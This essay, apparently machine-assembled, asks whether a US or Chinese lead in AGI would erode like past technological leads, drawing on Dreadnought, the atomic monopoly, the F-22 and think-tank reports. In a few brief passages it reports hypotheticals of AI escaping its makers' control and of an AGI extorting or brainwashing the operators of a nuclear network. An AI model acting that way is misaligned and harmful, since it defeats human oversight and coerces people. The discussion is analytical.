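# Would a lead in artificial general intelligence last? Arguments that it would escape the usual erosion of technological advantages

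## How technological leads have eroded, and why AGI might differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. A country that had either before its rivals would have a first-mover advantage. States have usually lost such advantages over rivals of similar strength within years or a few decades. Governments, AI companies and scholars of international security disagree about whether a lead in AGI would erode in the same way, or whether even a short lead could become permanent.

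The debate is mostly about the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the American share of the world's AI computing performance at about 75 percent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The gap between the two countries' best models is much narrower. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* puts it at two to three months, though observers once assumed it was more than a year.

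People who expect a lead in AGI to last often mean more than being ahead. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A country could be years ahead in AI and win most of its wars without having such an advantage. It could also have the advantage and never use it, since the definition concerns what the holder could do. Advocates of racing to AGI seldom use the term, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that quotes Bostrom's definition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", which is a considerably weaker claim.

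### Four ways to lose a lead

Imitation is the most familiar way that technological leads erode. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned *Dreadnought*, a turbine-driven battleship whose main guns were all of the largest size. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval leadership had ignored intelligence about the new design and obstructed German research on turbines. Yet *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) recounts that Germany copied the ship within three to five years. By the count the paper uses, the two fleets shot almost equally well at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, when 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit.

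Stealing a design saves a rival the work of finding it, as when Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project, but the rival still has to build it. During the Cold War, a spy ring run by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. At first the Soviet Union could make little use of the information because its milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough. In the early 1980s it bought better machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

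A countermeasure is a weapon, defence, tactic or policy that reduces the value of a rival's technology without copying it. China's anti-ship missiles are a current example. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) pointed out that such a missile costs between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed but replied that technological leaders can also force their rivals to spend. The American B-1 bomber made the Soviet Union spend heavily on air defences, which drew money away from weapons that might have threatened the United States. A countermeasure also does not provide the capability it counters. Missiles may keep a carrier away from the Chinese coast, but they cannot do for China what a carrier can, and China has been building carriers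 as well.

Diminishing returns can shrink a lead even if no rival acts against the leader. Once a technology matures, each further improvement costs more and changes less, while the follower is still making the large early gains. A country gains far more from its first spinning machines than a mill owner gains from replacing a good machine with a slightly better one. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, lists diminishing returns, diffusion and imitation as the causes that ended Britain's monopoly in machinery and American dominance in semiconductors, and offers both cases as examples of a general rule. Parliament had tried to protect Britain's monopoly by restricting the export of textile machinery until 1843.

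### The atomic monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly on atomic weapons from the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, just over four years. Even this monopoly did not give the United States control over what the Soviet Union did. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and it blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949.

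One reason was that the Americans had very few bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 they had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores that a bomb needs, when planners thought about four hundred bombs were necessary to defeat the Soviet Union. Technical trouble threatened to shut at least part of the Hanford reactor, where the plutonium came from, and the armed forces did not have enough teams to assemble even the bombs they had. President Truman learned the true situation only in 1947 and, by one witness's account, "looked grim and gray". Slow propeller-driven aircraft would have had to carry the bombs to their targets.

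The stockpile grew, but it is not clear that even a larger one would have been decisive. American officers who assessed an atomic offensive expected the opening attack, on seventy Soviet cities, to kill as many as 2.7 million people, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender by itself. The Red Army could have responded by moving into western Europe. Attacking while the United States still had its monopoly would therefore have started a terrible war with an uncertain result, and the Truman administration chose not to do it.

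A four-year lead in AGI might achieve more than the American lead in atomic weapons did. The United States needed years to get from a working bomb to a useful arsenal, whereas anyone with enough chips can copy a working AI model in minutes. But factories still have to make the chips and any weapons the model designs. How closely AGI would follow the atomic case depends on whether the speed of copying matters more than the delays in manufacturing.

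### Lasting, large and usable

People discussing technological leads tend to conflate how long a lead lasts, how large it is, and whether its holder can use it to control others before it fades. The American atomic monopoly was large but fairly brief, and the United States never turned it into control over others. American superiority in conventional weapons late in the Cold War lasted longer. In the view of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2019), the Soviet Union never matched American military technology, and the same superiority gave the United States a decisive edge over regional adversaries for more than two decades after the Cold War. The United States could use this lead against Iraq, but not to dictate terms to Moscow, which had nuclear weapons.

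The outcome depends on whether the lead lasts longer than the holder needs to convert it into domination. A six-month lead is ample if the holder can disarm its rivals in three months, but even a twenty-year lead is useless for domination if nothing the holder can build would disarm them. Some common evidence is therefore weaker than it looks. Chinese models trail American ones by two or three months, which shows that the present lead is short, but not how much two or three months would matter between a superintelligence and a system slightly below it. A vivid description of the weapons a superintelligence might invent shows at most that the lead would be large.

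Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), puts most of the weight on conversion. Stokes takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive. Supposing that it does, the country that has it must still apply it: AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks, and perform them more cheaply than the alternatives, before it yielded wealth or influence. In some areas, Stokes thinks, this could prove unworkable. The report considers five channels through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

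- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where the AI does not do what its makers want
- political effects further downstream

Loss of control could clearly leave the leader worse off than before, and the political effects might too. Stokes also divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries pursue it, one is close to building it, one has it alone, and both have it. Most people who discuss a decisive lead assume the third phase. But if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, the phases would be hard to tell apart, and a government might not know it had a monopoly until the monopoly had ended. Stokes does not treat the follower's position as hopeless, and recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it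 first.

Officials with experience of large military organisations have a more mundane worry about conversion, which is that militaries may struggle to adopt AI. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security, who often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

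### How good is the pattern?

Sytsma writes that commanding technological leads "have always eroded". This is literally true but not very informative, since everything erodes eventually. A version worth testing is that when one state gains a large lead over another of comparable wealth, industry and science, the other usually closes or neutralises it within a few decades at most. As evidence, people mainly cite contests between industrial powers from the late nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, such as Germany's copying of British battleships, Japan's rise as a naval power, and the Soviet Union's industrial and atomic programmes. These are well-known examples rather than a systematic count, so the claim can't be much more precise than "usually".

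The pattern of eroding leads comes from contests between comparable powers. Leads over much weaker societies have supported domination for generations; Pruet and colleagues mention the steamships and quinine that extended European military reach. If AGI made its owner many times stronger within a few years, the United States and China might stop being comparable powers, and the pattern would no longer apply to them. Anyone who cites the pattern against a lasting AGI lead is assuming that the two countries would remain comparable, and that assumption is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

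Gilli and Gilli think the pattern describes the past well enough, but that copying a rival's best weapons has become much harder. Most scholars of international relations had assumed that latecomers avoid the leader's mistakes and research costs, and so enjoy what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli ask why, if that were still generally true, any state would pay to innovate when it could wait and copy.

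Their explanation starts with complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on a thousand lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows faster than the number of parts, and tolerances have become tiny. Three screw heads sticking out an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar.

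An imitator therefore needs "absorptive capacity", meaning laboratories, test facilities, machine tools and trained people, that is itself close to the frontier and that civilian industry no longer supplies. In the First World War a car maker could switch to aircraft engines within a year or so, but no such switch is possible with a modern fighter. The imitator also needs tacit knowledge that no blueprint contains, which makes up much of what engineers know about a complex weapon. They learned it by trial and error, and it is spread over thousands of people, so a defector or a stolen file carries only a fraction of it. Even the original maker can lose it. When the US Navy tried to reproduce Fogbank, a warhead material from the 1980s, it had few records and almost all the experienced staff had gone. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

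To test this, Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's copying of *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. They chose China because it ought to have been an easy case for the conventional view. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, and it had decades of help from Russian, Israeli and other foreign industry. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the programme began, with an older, underpowered engine and features that make it easier to detect than the F-22. It was also not very cheap, at an estimated $100 million to $120 million per aircraft, compared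 with about $143 million for the F-22.

This is good evidence that stolen designs can be worth much less than people assume. It is weaker evidence for a general law, because there are only two cases and they differ in much besides complexity. The judgement that the J-20 is inferior relies partly on anonymous sources and press reports about a secret aircraft, and it stops in 2018. A gap that has lasted twenty years may still close within thirty, and Gilli and Gilli say that China may well catch up, though not quickly or cheaply. *International Security*, which published their article, soon carried a reply from two other scholars, along with the Gillis' response (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*). One of the two, Michael Horowitz, was among the writers whom the Gillis had quoted as thinking that states can copy particular technologies without much difficulty.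 The Gillis' case also bears only on how long a lead lasts, not on how much power it gives. The United States has had the F-22 since 2005 and still has not been able to tell China what to do.

AGI might prove as easy to imitate as *Dreadnought* or as hard as the F-22. Gilli and Gilli expected imitation to become harder as AI entered weapons, because each country would have to learn by trial and error how to integrate it. They made a similar argument about ships and aircraft in a policy brief for NATO's defence college (Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*). A trained AI model, however, is a file, and a copy works as well as the original on suitable chips, whereas the drawings for a jet engine are not enough to build one. The knowledge of how to train the next model seems harder to copy, as with the jet engine, since much of it lies in the experience and working habits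 of a few large teams.

Part of the Gillis' argument is that computers, including AI, can only complement the judgement of experienced designers. In 2019 they could reasonably set aside the possibility of AGI, which by definition could replace that judgement. AGI might help a follower work out for itself the tacit knowledge that blueprints leave out, but it might equally let the leader add complexity faster than anyone could follow.

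### Why AGI might be an exception

The case that an AGI lead would escape erosion consists of four claims. AGI works in every domain, so a rival could not make up for lagging in it by being strong elsewhere. It can invent, so the leader could defeat each countermeasure soon after a rival thought of it. It can do AI research, so a lead in AI would grow. And it may do all this so fast that rivals would have no time to copy the leader.

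Each claim has met an objection. A general technology still has to be made to work in one application after another, and some defences, above all nuclear weapons, work against many kinds of threat. A rival whose AI is a few months behind can also invent countermeasures. Self-improvement may run into diminishing returns or a shortage of chips. However fast an AI thinks, building factories and power stations and testing weapons will take time, and spies may meanwhile steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But even if its technology leaked, a leader might outgrow its rivals economically through income and investment, a possibility Sytsma models.

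The sceptics include the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another essay from the centre, grants that an AGI might find the easiest way through an enemy's prepared defences but adds that even this would take considerable effort. In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller warn against an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage. They would rather make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out a crisis.

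Other writers think the answer depends on certain conditions. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on global risks, said that the stakes of the competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI. If it does not, the leader could have unrivalled power to coerce. A commentary published by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treats nuclear deterrence as the most important element of the AGI race. According to Segal, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union would never catch up if models still need colossal amounts of energy, computing and capital and can also improve themselves. That leaves open what would happen between the United States and China.

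*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences cheaply. It quotes Amodei, who has written that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. This view assumes that the leader would keep control of its own AI. Proponents of what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine" expect similarly rapid progress but reject that assumption, so they don't think anyone would win the race.

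Not everyone who expects a lasting lead favours racing for it. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the length of the winner's monopoly at "near infinity", compared with four years for the atomic monopoly, and warns that this could push both governments to launch unsafe systems. Ben Zweibelson, writing for the Marine Corps University Press, expects AI beyond human ability within a decade or less and foresees an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought (Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*). If that is right, past cases offer little guidance. Aschenbrenner gives a more specific reason, which is easier to examine. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country could not compensate for falling behind in superintelligence with something else, as it can with stealth or hypersonic missiles.

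## Generality: whether rivals can answer AGI one countermeasure at a time

Aschenbrenner's claim that nothing could substitute for superintelligence depends on its generality, since it would help its owner in almost any field that a rival turned to instead. With the usually unstated steps put in, the argument is this:

1. The countermeasures that blunted earlier technological leads each worked against a particular weapon or a small family of weapons.
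2. AGI would give its holder large advantages in many fields at about the same time.
3. If a rival blocked one of these advantages, the holder could turn the same AI to another field faster than the rival could prepare a defence there.
4. Success in one field, or in a few, would be enough to dominate the rival.
5. The rival has no single measure that would protect it in every field.
6. A rival that answers AGI one countermeasure at a time will therefore lose in the end.

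The claim about past countermeasures is roughly right. China's anti-ship missiles threaten carriers but do nothing about American submarines, satellites or financial sanctions. As for the range of fields AGI might affect, Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of the Perry World House collection, sorts the hopes of AGI's advocates into four groups: military and cyber power that nobody can resist, defences that nobody can penetrate, explosive economic growth, and control of information good enough to "reprogram adversary political systems". RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* adds that AGI could upset recurring contests in warfare, such as those between hiding and searching forces, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones.

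Defenders of the argument say least about why success in a few fields would be enough to dominate a rival. A country could be far ahead in propaganda, drug discovery and drone design and still be unable to dictate terms to another great power. Advantages in many fields allow domination only if one is decisive by itself or several combine to remove whatever the rival relies on to survive.

### Fearon's threats and responses

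In an imaginary exchange in Fearon's chapter in the same collection, one speaker proposes that an AGI could break into a rival's nuclear command network and disable it or take it over. The other answers that the rival could rigorously "air-gap" the network, cutting every connection to outside systems. The first then proposes that the AGI could get round the air gap by working out how to extort or brainwash the people who run the network, or even the country's leaders. Fearon admits to having no answer to this, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the country's five worst problems in that case.

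Even if AGI made a perfect missile defence possible, which Fearon is not sure physics and engineering allow, a nuclear power could instead smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance, perhaps by the routes that drug traffickers use. If AGI were so good at recognising patterns that it could detect all such smuggling, Fearon says, "that would really be something."

The attack in this exchange moves from computers to people, then to missile defence, then to border control, and the rival needs a different measure each time. Up to a point, then, the exchange illustrates the argument from generality. But Fearon uses it to show what goes wrong when people argue without setting limits on what AGI can do. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit, someone can always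 imagine another threat, and no defence could count as evidence against the argument.

Even if AGI had unlimited powers, that would not be a good reason to race for it. Fearon writes that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

This complaint shows that the argument is too vague to test, not that it is false. The same complaint applies to the defender, who can always imagine one more decoy or smuggling route. Zweibelson responds to this difficulty by calling for a new philosophy of war, "techno-eschatology". But if nobody can reason about what AGI would do, there are no grounds for predicting that its owner would stay ahead.

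The remedy is to describe a capability and its limits before asking who would win. If an AI finds software flaws a hundred times faster than human experts, for example, one can ask which military systems it could reach over a network, how quickly the other side repairs flaws, and whether the other side has a similar AI. These questions don't arise if the AI is assumed to get past every defence.

Fearon suggests several limits that would hold even for a superintelligence. It could not break the laws of physics or foresee a random choice. If a general picked the direction of an attack by tossing coins in private, a superintelligence could not work out the direction before the order went out. It could not exactly predict events that depend on vast numbers of unobserved details, such as next week's lottery numbers or the weather in Beijing on a particular day many months ahead. It would also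 have trouble getting large organisations to change what they do, because their members want different things and keep information to themselves.

Fearon acknowledges that these limits are loose. Choosing a plan by coin toss protects it only until somebody acts on it, and only if the AGI has not already won over the general. But randomness is as useful for hiding a missile launcher as for varying a patrol's route, so defenders can rely on it even in fields where they have not yet identified the threat.

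### Ten defences and ten means of retaliation

A calculation illustrates the argument from generality. Suppose a country faces ten kinds of AI-enabled attack, and its defence against each has a 90 percent chance of holding. If the defences succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the country has about a 65 percent chance of at least one defeat. With twenty kinds of attack, the chance that every defence holds falls to about 12 percent.

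Now suppose that the holder of AGI wants to disarm a rival that has ten independent means of retaliation, and that the holder can block each with probability 0.9. By the same calculation, it would block all ten only 35 percent of the time, so the rival could retaliate 65 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of blocking all ten, the holder would need to block each with a probability of about 0.99.

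The more steps an operation needs, the more reliable each step must be. Fearon thinks a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. For an operation with a thousand essential steps to have a 90 percent chance of success, each step would have to fail less than once in about 9,500 attempts. A competent attacker would add backups, such as a second missile aimed at each target, so fewer steps would be essential. But nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success.

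The odds therefore favour whichever side can reach its goal despite some failures, and that depends on what each country wants. A country trying to match the leader in every field cannot fail in any, but one that wants only to stay independent can lose in several, as long as no loss is fatal and it can still retaliate. The AGI holder needs only one success in ten to gain an advantage, but it may need all ten to dominate.

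The consequences of failure matter too. A country whose disarming strike fails may lose its cities, while a hacker who fails can try again the next day. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of getting in at least once. Mueller argues that an attack with even a tiny chance of success is worth trying if it costs almost nothing, and that some attacks on AI facilities would be very cheap.

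All these calculations assume that each means of retaliation works or fails independently of the others, and a general capability may remove that independence. For example, if submarines, mobile missiles and bombers all wait for orders from the same command system, an attacker who disables that system stops all three. In the extreme case, the ten means of retaliation either all work or all fail, so an attacker who can block any one of them with probability 0.9 blocks all ten with probability 0.9.

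A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker's AI has found a flaw common to all ten and uses it to block them all, and that otherwise the attacker blocks each one independently with probability 0.8. The attacker still blocks any particular one 90 percent of the time, but blocks all ten 55 percent of the time instead of 35.

If a country needs all ten of its defences to hold, and each holds 90 percent of the time, dependence between them helps on paper. In the extreme case, they hold or fail together, so all ten hold 90 percent of the time. But this is little comfort if the dependence comes from a shared flaw, because an AI that was good at finding such flaws would also lower that 90 percent.

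A country that wants its retaliatory forces to survive should therefore avoid parts that those forces share. Using different codes, suppliers, crews and launchers for each force helps, as do air gaps. But people operate all of these forces, so an AGI that could reliably manipulate people would be much more dangerous than one that could only break into computers.

### Uneven abilities and separate equipment

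AGI might not produce advantages in many fields at the same time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to reach different parts of the economy and society at different times, so neither the United States nor China would face an advance in every field at once. Mazarr also thinks that biology, scientific discovery in general and strategic decisions are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains.

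Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a definition of superintelligence as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Such a system could still be uneven. It could be a thousand times better than people at finding software flaws but only slightly better at running a military campaign, and a slight advantage over human planners would not necessarily decide a war.

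But unevenness is less reassuring if the strong fields are the decisive ones. A country that could read all of its rival's military communications might not need to be ahead in biology. Mazarr forecasts many small steps, and progress will look that way to the country making it, but a rival that missed enough of the steps might see a sudden change.

Moving from one field to another also takes more than a new instruction to the AI. Fearon gives the example of an AGI with brilliant ideas about drone swarms. People still have to make a thousand small decisions to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces have to make thousands more before they can use the drones in battle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who similarly argue that brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production.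 If a rival finds a way to defeat the drones, the factories that made them are not much use for detecting submarines.

This objection is much stronger in some fields than in others. An AI that writes software can switch from hacking banks to hacking power stations without a new factory, and propaganda, intelligence analysis and planning do not need new factories either. The holder of AGI could move quickly between fields that produce information, but only slowly between fields that produce hardware. A rival would therefore do well to reduce its dependence on vulnerable networks first.

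AGI might also shorten the organisational delays, since an army of robots directed by AI would have fewer officers with conflicting preferences. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect could be to improve the arms industry, but that such an improvement would probably depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

### Electricity and computing

Electricity and computing are also useful for nearly everything, and neither made any country permanently superior. Armed forces adopted electricity over many decades, in telegraphs, searchlights, radios, submarine batteries and eventually radar. Britain, Germany and the United States all developed radar in the 1930s, largely in secret from one another. Each application needed its own inventors and equipment, which gave rivals time to adopt electricity too.

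Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that a general-purpose technology has broad military effects, but that these arrive late and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. Their main case is electricity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on this work in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) to argue that no country is likely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the weapons that matter most, such as drones.

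Computing is a less comforting precedent. Most industrial countries adopted it, but the Soviet Union never caught up. It was building copies of IBM's mainframes by the early 1970s, yet was still years behind when it collapsed in 1991. A general technology can spread widely and still leave a particular rival behind for decades. This lead did not allow the United States to control the Soviet Union, but it helped improve American conventional weapons.

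AGI differs from electricity and computers in that it could do much of the work of inventing its own applications. People had to invent radar, and for most of the history of computing they also had to design the weapons that computers helped make possible. Both sides had people capable of such work. If AGI did it fast enough, the decades that separated the telegraph from radar might shrink to a few years. The history of electricity is still good evidence that wide usefulness does not by itself produce a lasting lead. If AGI produced one, the cause would have to be its ability to invent quickly.

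### Rivals with general AI of their own

The argument from generality compares a country that has AGI with one that has nothing similar. But a rival only months behind the leader, as China is now, would also have a fairly general AI. It could use that AI to find flaws in its own software, design decoys and plan defences in all the same fields.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the difference this makes with numbered levels of AI capability. If progress is fairly smooth, as it may be, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The size of the gap would then matter, not who reaches a particular level first. Advocates of racing seem to imagine instead a level at which AI gives a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including countries just one level below. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a decisive military advantage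 would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the gains were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep up.

A general technology also makes imitation more rewarding. When the Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made quiet propellers, it gained only quieter submarines. A country that copied a general model, by theft or by its own research, would get help in every field at once. It would not have to counter each of the leader's advantages separately, although it would still need the chips to run the model and the equipment to apply it.

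Even if both countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could run more copies. By Segal's figures, the United States has about five times China's AI computing performance. If ten fields mattered, and China had to spread its computing evenly across them while the United States concentrated on one, the United States would have fifty times as much computing in that field. This exaggerates China's disadvantage, because a defender often needs less effort than an attacker, a solution in one field may help in another, and ordinary customers use much of the computing. But generality could still help a leader whose model is no better than its rival's, if the leader can hide where it is concentrating its computing.

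### Answers that work in many fields

Instead of answering AGI one countermeasure at a time, a rival can invest in measures that work against many kinds of attack, including some nobody has thought of yet. If these measures are good enough, the argument from generality fails no matter how many fields AGI covers.

Redundancy is one of them. A country with spare communication links and copies of its important data in several places is better protected against missiles, saboteurs and hackers, provided the copies do not share a flaw. Mueller also recommends concealment, spare capacity among allies, the ability to rebuild, and avoiding single points of failure. Strengthening individual targets is much less general, because protecting a data centre from a missile, software from a hacker, and a researcher from assassination or bribery each requires different measures.

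Mueller also describes the drawbacks of these measures. A country has to pay for most of them in advance. Many slow AI research, which a government that thinks it vital to get AGI first will be reluctant to accept. An attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, so a partial scheme may achieve little. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, is more optimistic about the cost. He argues that resilience could itself be a source of strategic advantage if we subtract the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption from the gains from AI.

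Deterrence is more general still, because a threat to retaliate against a serious attack applies whether the attack comes by missile, by computer or by a method the victim has never seen. But the victim must know who was responsible, and cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can be hard to trace. AGI might therefore make deniable attacks more attractive than open ones. The victim must also be able to retaliate, and whether nuclear forces would survive an AGI-assisted attack is a separate question.

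A rival could also attack the AI itself. Destroying the data centres that run an AGI would weaken it in every field at once. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that sought it. Mazarr does not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and become resilient enough not to have to rely on the promise.

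RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy also favors resilience. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolved. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Although they wrote it for the United States, China could adopt most of the same measures if it fell behind.

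However, resilience is the only part of the strategy that would help against many kinds of attack. The other part, developing a counter to each new AI-enabled weapon, is the one-at-a-time method that will fail if the argument from generality is right. The strategy is meant to make this method faster. An anonymous blog assessment, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes plans for a Strategic AI Response Agency and for a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military applications abroad.

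The assessment objects that new defence agencies tend to slow decisions down. It also says it is contradictory to doubt that spies could tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on them to spot dangerous uses of AI. This contradiction is not very serious, because a new weapon usually needs tests, factories and training exercises, which are easier to observe than the abilities of a model inside a data centre. But looking for these signs would not help much against a cyberweapon, which needs none of them.

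A more important objection to the Cold War comparison in the same assessment is that AGI might improve itself, whereas nuclear weapons do not. If it does, surviving the transition could merely postpone "strategic irrelevance". A resilient country with a working deterrent would still be hard to conquer, but it could fall steadily further behind in everything else. It would also have to develop new countermeasures as fast as an AI could redesign weapons, which human engineers probably could not do without comparable AI.

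## Countermeasures devised by AI: whether the leader can keep defeating rivals' responses

When one side fields a new weapon, the other tends to find a way to counter it, and the first side then improves the weapon or introduces a different one. In a November 2025 essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger gives the war in Ukraine as an example. As drones became more important there, both armies invested in jammers to cut the drones' radio links and in nets to catch them. Drone makers then got round the jammers by controlling some drones over long fibre-optic cables.

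The argument for a lasting AGI lead is that its holder would defeat every countermeasure its rivals devised. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" and think a country that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison is loose, since Cortés was also helped by tens of thousands of local allies and by smallpox. An AGI might predict how rivals will respond, so that the leader has its next measure ready. It might find and repair the leader's own weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It might also obstruct rivals' AI projects, so that their countermeasures come late or never.

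### How much faster design would help

Suppose the leader fields a new measure every n months, and the rival needs c months to counter each one. The leader is then ahead for c out of every n months, or all the time if c is at least as long as n:

share of time ahead = min(1, c/n)

With c = 6 and n = 12, the leader is ahead half the time. Suppose AI halves the leader's design time. If design takes only 2 of the 12 months, and building, testing and training take the rest, n falls to 11 and the leader is ahead 55 percent of the time. Even instant design would raise that only to 60 percent. The gain is larger for software, because design is most of the work. If design took 11 of the 12 months, halving it would cut n to 6.5 and put the leader ahead 92 percent of the time.

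The rival may have AI too. If design work takes two of the rival's six months and AI halves that time too, c falls to 5 while n falls to 11. The leader's share then drops to 45 percent, lower than before either side had AI, because the month each side saves is a larger fraction of the shorter cycle.

This formula ignores how far ahead the leader is. Being able to blind a rival's radars for one week is worth more than having a slightly better jammer for eleven months, if the leader uses the week. Also, n is the interval between new measures, not the time each one takes to develop. With two teams on staggered schedules, the leader could field a new measure every six months even if each took twelve to develop, and it would then always be ahead. But the second team would have to guess the rival's response, because it would start work before seeing it.

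### Guessing the rival's response

Let p be the probability that the guess is right. If it is, the next measure is ready after six months, just as the rival's countermeasure arrives. If it is wrong, the next measure takes twelve months. An average round then lasts 12 − 6p months, and the leader is ahead for six of them, or 1/(2 − p) of the time. A leader that guessed right half the time would be ahead two thirds of the time.

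Weisiger doubts that any intelligence could reliably guess a rival's response, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, like the general in Fearon's example who tosses coins. If the rival has four equally good responses and picks one at random, even a perfect intelligence will guess right only a quarter of the time, and will be ahead 57 percent of the time. The leader could prepare for all four responses, though this might take four times the resources. Or it might use its AI to spoil three of them in advance, leaving the rival only one. Weisiger's argument applies much more to what AGI could predict than to what it could invent.

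In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professional players over 120,000 hands, although it could not see their cards and they varied their play. But it lost many individual hands. A better strategist's advantage shows reliably only over many rounds, and a state that stakes its survival on one confrontation may not get another.

Even the best available plan can therefore be a gamble. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, when the main attack came through the Ardennes while British and French forces were moving into the Low Countries. If Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and diverted those forces, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble, but it could not have removed the risk. It could have reduced it if it had been able to read the Allies' messages.

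Weisiger also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots, as present AI does, and adversaries to look for them. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player of the board game Go, exploited such a blind spot to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program, using a simple strategy that professionals would not normally try. But another program had found the strategy. A rival without good AI of its own might never discover where the leader's AI is weak.

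### AI against a hardened network

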